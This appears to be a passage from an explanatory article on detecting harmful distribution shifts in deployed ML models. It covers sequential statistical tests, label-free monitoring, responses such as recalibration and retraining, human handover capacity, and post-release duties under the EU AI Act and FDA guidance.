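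Suppose the model made 46 errors on 1,000 images before release. With δ at 5 per cent, the exact calculation gives a U of 6.1 per cent. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the alarm goes off when L_t exceeds 8.1 per cent. If the true error rate is 10 per cent and λ is chosen to suit it, each error multiplies the money by 1.23 and each correct answer by 0.98, and the alarm takes about 1,700 labelled images on average. With λ chosen to suit each rate, it takes about 150 images at a true rate of 15 per cent and about 60 at 20 per cent. A real test needs somewhat more, because nobody knows the best λ in advance. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) gives the same pattern for a related method, whose expected delay depends inversely on the increase in loss.

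The choice of bound affects which shifts trigger the alarm. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler formula that ignores how much the errors vary, would put U at 8.9 per cent. The alarm would then require a lower bound above 10.9 per cent, so a rise to 10 per cent would almost never trigger it. Podkopaev and Ramdas also found in simulations that bounds that account for variance detected harmful shifts sooner.

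The betting bound assumes a constant error rate in use. For a rate that drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound on the average rate since monitoring began, but late changes are hard to detect because they move that average slowly. If the model's error rate is 4.6 per cent for 10,000 labelled cases and then jumps to 10 per cent, the average doesn't reach 8.1 per cent until about 18,400 cases later. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. The procedure then guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, which is 20 steps when δ is 5 per cent. A hospital that wants to guarantee an average of 10,000 steps has to set δ at 0.01 per cent.

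The test also requires a loss with a fixed maximum, independent cases and true labels. The labels can arrive late, but this delays the alarm. If outcomes take 30 days and the hospital treats 100 patients a day, it will treat 3,000 patients before the first label arrives. MAPIE, an open-source library, implements the test. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the betting approach in a more general framework for monitoring risks in changing data.

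### Monitoring with few labels or none

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) estimate a deployed model's errors when labels aren't available. A second model learns from labelled cases which inputs the first model tends to get wrong. It only needs to separate most of the high-error cases from the rest, even if it predicts the size of each error inaccurately. The developers set a cut-off that catches as many high-error cases as possible while keeping false flags below a chosen share of all flags, which was 20 per cent in the experiments.

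Suppose that 11 per cent of the labelled cases are high-error cases. The second model flags 10 per cent of all cases, of which 8 points are high-error and 2 points are false flags. After release, the flagged share rises to 15 per cent. The method subtracts the original false flags:

P_use(high error) ≥ P_use(flagged) − P_train(flagged and low error) = 15 − 2 = 13 per cent.

The more sensitive of their two tests compares this 13 per cent with the 8 per cent caught before release. It raises an alarm if the difference exceeds the tolerance and the margins for sampling error, which it calculates to allow for repeated checks.

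The subtraction is valid only if false flags don't become a larger share of all cases after release. If the extra 5 points are patients the first model diagnoses correctly, the alarm is false. Amoukou and colleagues report only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings.

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only false alarms. If the hospital changes its definition of pneumonia, the images and the flags stay the same, so the method gives no warning. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) instead track disagreement between predictive models and report few false alarms under harmless shifts. Their method also works without labels, so it too would miss a change in p(y|x) alone.

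Amoukou and colleagues first tested artificial shifts, in which groups that were scarce in training became more common. Their method detected 83 per cent of the harmful shifts, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. This is a generous measure, because a shift counted as harmful only if the same kind of test detected it when given the true errors. They then trained income models on census data from single US states in 2014 and applied them to other states and years. The method detected 48 per cent of harmful shifts, and about 2 per cent of its alarms were false. Changes in p(y|x) probably explain some of the misses, since Liu, Wang and colleagues found that such changes caused most of the serious losses in similar data. An alarm from this method is therefore good evidence of harm, but the method misses so many harmful shifts that the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence of safety.

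A few true labels remove the need for the assumption about false flags. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label the unlabelled cases, then correct for its mistakes. In its simplest form, their estimate of the error rate is

(error on unlabelled cases, by predicted labels) + (error on labelled cases, by true labels) − (error on labelled cases, by predicted labels).

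If these three figures are 12, 10 and 13 per cent, the estimate is 9 per cent. The second model overstated the error by 3 points on the labelled cases, so the method subtracts 3 points from its figure of 12 per cent for the other cases. The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the second model is, but a better model makes it more precise. The method also uses earlier data to set a multiplier that gives the predicted labels less weight when they are less useful. The estimates then go into the same kind of sequential test.

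The guarantee requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of the same stream, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as free of assumptions. If staff label only the cases they find difficult, the correction will be wrong for the rest.

The monitor raised alarms modestly sooner than a test that used the labels alone. On photographs with increasing noise, it received 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step and raised an alarm about 160 steps after the true error had crossed the limit, compared with about 200 for the labels-only test. A method without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. On a language model that answered questions, the delays were about 220 steps for the monitor and 250 for the labels-only test. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm in most of these experiments. A hospital that accepted only 5 per cent would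 have to wait longer for an alarm.

### Overlapping outcomes and self-updating models

Successive cases in a live system are often related. Suppose a model predicts every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next 24 hours. The windows for two successive predictions overlap by 23 hours, so a single deterioration can produce a long run of errors.

Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured the effect of such overlap on a related sequential test that assumes the order of the scores carries no information. They simulated forecasts of the next 96 time steps, with nothing harmful to detect. The test raised an alarm in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh outcomes, in line with its guarantee, but in 58 or 59 when successive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 outcomes. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the guarantee, as long as the forecasting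 model did not change. For the sepsis model, using one randomly chosen hour per patient would be a sensible start, although one outbreak may still affect several patients on the same ward.

Some systems also update themselves after every outcome, which can prevent a monitor from detecting a shift. In another experiment by Han and colleagues, a lasting change raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when the monitor tracked the errors of the original, frozen model, but in none when it tracked the updated model. There may have been no alarms because the updated model adapted successfully, but operators would still want to know that conditions had changed. They can keep a frozen copy running in the background to detect such changes.

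Automatic responses to an alarm can do more damage than the shift itself. In the same study, an alarm made the system reset part of its memory and learn faster. With immediate feedback, errors grew out of control in 60 of 450 runs, including some on clean weather data after a brief disturbance. Removing the reset reduced this to 1 run in 450. These results come from one design of self-updating forecaster, but they give good reason to test the response as thoroughly as the alarm.

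### Choosing a response

After an alarm, operators first have to limit the harm, often before they know the cause. They can then check for software faults and label a random sample of recent cases, as they would before release. The type of shift determines which lasting response makes sense.

| Response | Where it fits | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain and hand over | Unfamiliar inputs that a rule or detector can identify | Someone must be able to take the case |
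| Narrow the operating domain | Skew or missing support in a recorded group | The group loses the service |
| Recalibrate | Label shift, or concept shift that leaves the ranking of cases intact | It can't correct a wrong ranking |
| Retrain with more cases or new weights | Skew or covariate shift | Old labels must still be right |
| Retrain on new labels | Concept shift | New labels take time to collect |
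| Withdraw | Serious harm with no quick remedy | The older method may be worse |

If every patient's odds of sepsis double, the model's ranking of patients by risk is still correct, so the hospital only needs a new conversion from scores to probabilities. If the disease now affects different patients, the ranking itself is wrong, and a new conversion won't fix it. Withdrawing a model can be temporary, as when the University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in 2020.

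Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, tested a rule for choosing between some of these responses. The rule is to leave the model unchanged if the inputs have changed little, recalibrate it after a moderate change if its predicted probabilities have become inaccurate, and retrain it after a large change. The study used 1.35 million loans, with a model trained on those issued before 2010 and evaluated each year to 2018.

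| Policy | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 |
| Rule (one retraining, two recalibrations) | 0.641 |

The rule achieved more than half of the gain from yearly retraining with far fewer updates. Rahman and Tabassum also report that it gave the steadiest performance, but the confidence intervals for the policies overlap. They chose the rule's thresholds using the same nine years on which they tested it, so it had the benefit of hindsight. The experiment also recalibrates each year's model with the outcomes of loans issued the year before, many of which a real lender would not yet know. On the paper's cost scale, one retraining and two recalibrations should total 7 units, but the paper reports 12, possibly because that figure includes the initial training. The evidence supports considering recalibration and retraining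 separately, but it is too weak to recommend these thresholds.

### When nobody is ready to take over

Handing a case to a person helps only if that person has the time and skill to deal with it. The detector in the earlier alarm example produced 585 alarms a day. If two radiologists have a combined 16 hours a day for reviews and each review takes five minutes, they can clear 192 alarms. The other 393 join a queue that grows every day. Since the radiologists can't tell which alarms are correct without reviewing them, about two thirds of the truly unfamiliar cases also wait.

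Handing control of a car to the driver works only if the driver has time to react. At 40 mph, a car travels about 18 metres a second, so a driver who needs five seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake will cover about 90 metres first. In the Tesla crashes that NHTSA had reviewed, the warning, if there was one, came just before impact and left too little time to react. McAllister and colleagues' robot-car figures don't account for this delay, so they show the most that handing over could achieve.

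People also lose practice at tasks that a system usually performs, and the cases it hands over are likely to be unusual. A hospital can prepare by having radiologists read some ordinary scans unaided. It should also measure the accuracy and delay of readings for the cases handed over, and set the abstention threshold based on how many reviews staff can complete. If that threshold still leaves too many dangerous cases with the model, the hospital has to narrow the operating domain or withdraw the system.

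### How retraining can harm the original population

Retraining on recent data can make a model worse for patients it used to serve well. In the earlier brightness example, most of the training images came from scanner A, so the model's single setting was 0.95a + 0.05b, close to A's best value, a. If the hospital retrains the model only on new images from scanner B, the setting moves to B's best value, b, and the loss on A's images becomes 400 times as large. A larger network could fit both scanners, but training it on B alone would do nothing to keep it accurate on A.

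Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, study this problem under covariate shift. Their example is a model from one hospital that developers update with images from another hospital's new scanners. They prove that the change in the model's expected loss on the original population, in either direction, is at most the sum of four terms:

|R_old(new model) − R_old(old model)| ≤ G_old + G_new + D + S.

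G_old and G_new measure how much each model's loss on its own training sample differs from its expected loss on the population that sample came from. D is the difference between the two models' losses on their respective training samples. It comes from the change of data and the change of model, and the model change's contribution is limited by how much the two models' outputs differ on the new data. S is the difference in the new model's expected loss between the two populations. It depends on how far apart the populations' inputs are and how sharply the new model's loss changes with the input.

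Anjidani and colleagues approximate these quantities in practice, so they recommend the result for diagnosis and for ranking candidate models. They combined the change in outputs and the shift in inputs into a score for deciding whether to release an update. On 20 models adapted from photographs to sketches, the score perfectly separated the updates that did more than a set amount of harm on photographs from the rest (AUC 1.00). But a standard confidence score reached 0.98, and 20 models are too few to show that the difference matters.

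Another experiment by Anjidani and colleagues shows why similar inputs don't guarantee safety. They adapted a model from photographs to paintings, choosing the paintings to reduce one measure of the distance between the two sets. As the number of labelled paintings rose from 50 to 250, the distance fell from 0.177 to 0.098, but the change in loss on photographs grew from 3.35 to 4.48. When they chose paintings using a different distance measure, the change in loss shrank from 5.82 to 5.11. They present the second measure as more stable, though the change in loss was still larger than with the first.

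A hospital that has kept labelled images from its original patients can run the old and new models on them. It should compare the results for each important group as well as the average. Including old cases in the new training set also helps, unless a concept shift has made their labels wrong. The TRACE score is most useful when the old population has no current labels, but its analysis does not cover label shift or concept shift.

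Retraining can also introduce errors when a model's predictions have changed the outcomes in the new training data. In the earlier sepsis example, treatment reduced the recorded rate among flagged patients from 40 to 10 per cent. A new model trained on these records would learn that such patients are at low risk, and might stop raising the alerts that protected them. To avoid this, the developers need to record who received treatment because of an alert and account for it when retraining.

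### Duties after release

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, following a written plan (Article 72). Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning of them, or within 10 days if someone has died (Article 73). The Act adds fewer reporting requirements for medical devices because they already have their own incident rules. Organisations that use a high-risk system must monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider. They must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (Article 26). This requirement addresses poor preparation more directly than excessive workload.

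These duties apply only to systems classified as high-risk, and the postponed rules for them start in December 2027 or August 2028. The Act doesn't specify a statistical test, a tolerance or a minimum number of labels. A provider could therefore write a plan that tracks only inputs, so a buyer should ask how the plan would detect concept shift.

In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise planned changes to a medical device in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. Under the agency's guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the changes, set out a protocol for developing and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the protocol. Other changes that could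 significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally still need a new submission.

When a manufacturer intends to retrain a model, reviewers can use the protocol to prevent harm to the original patients. They can ask which earlier groups the manufacturer will test again, how large a drop in performance in any of them would block the update, and how quickly hospitals could return to the old version. In September 2025 the FDA also asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, including what should trigger a closer assessment and how to respond. The request did not create new requirements.
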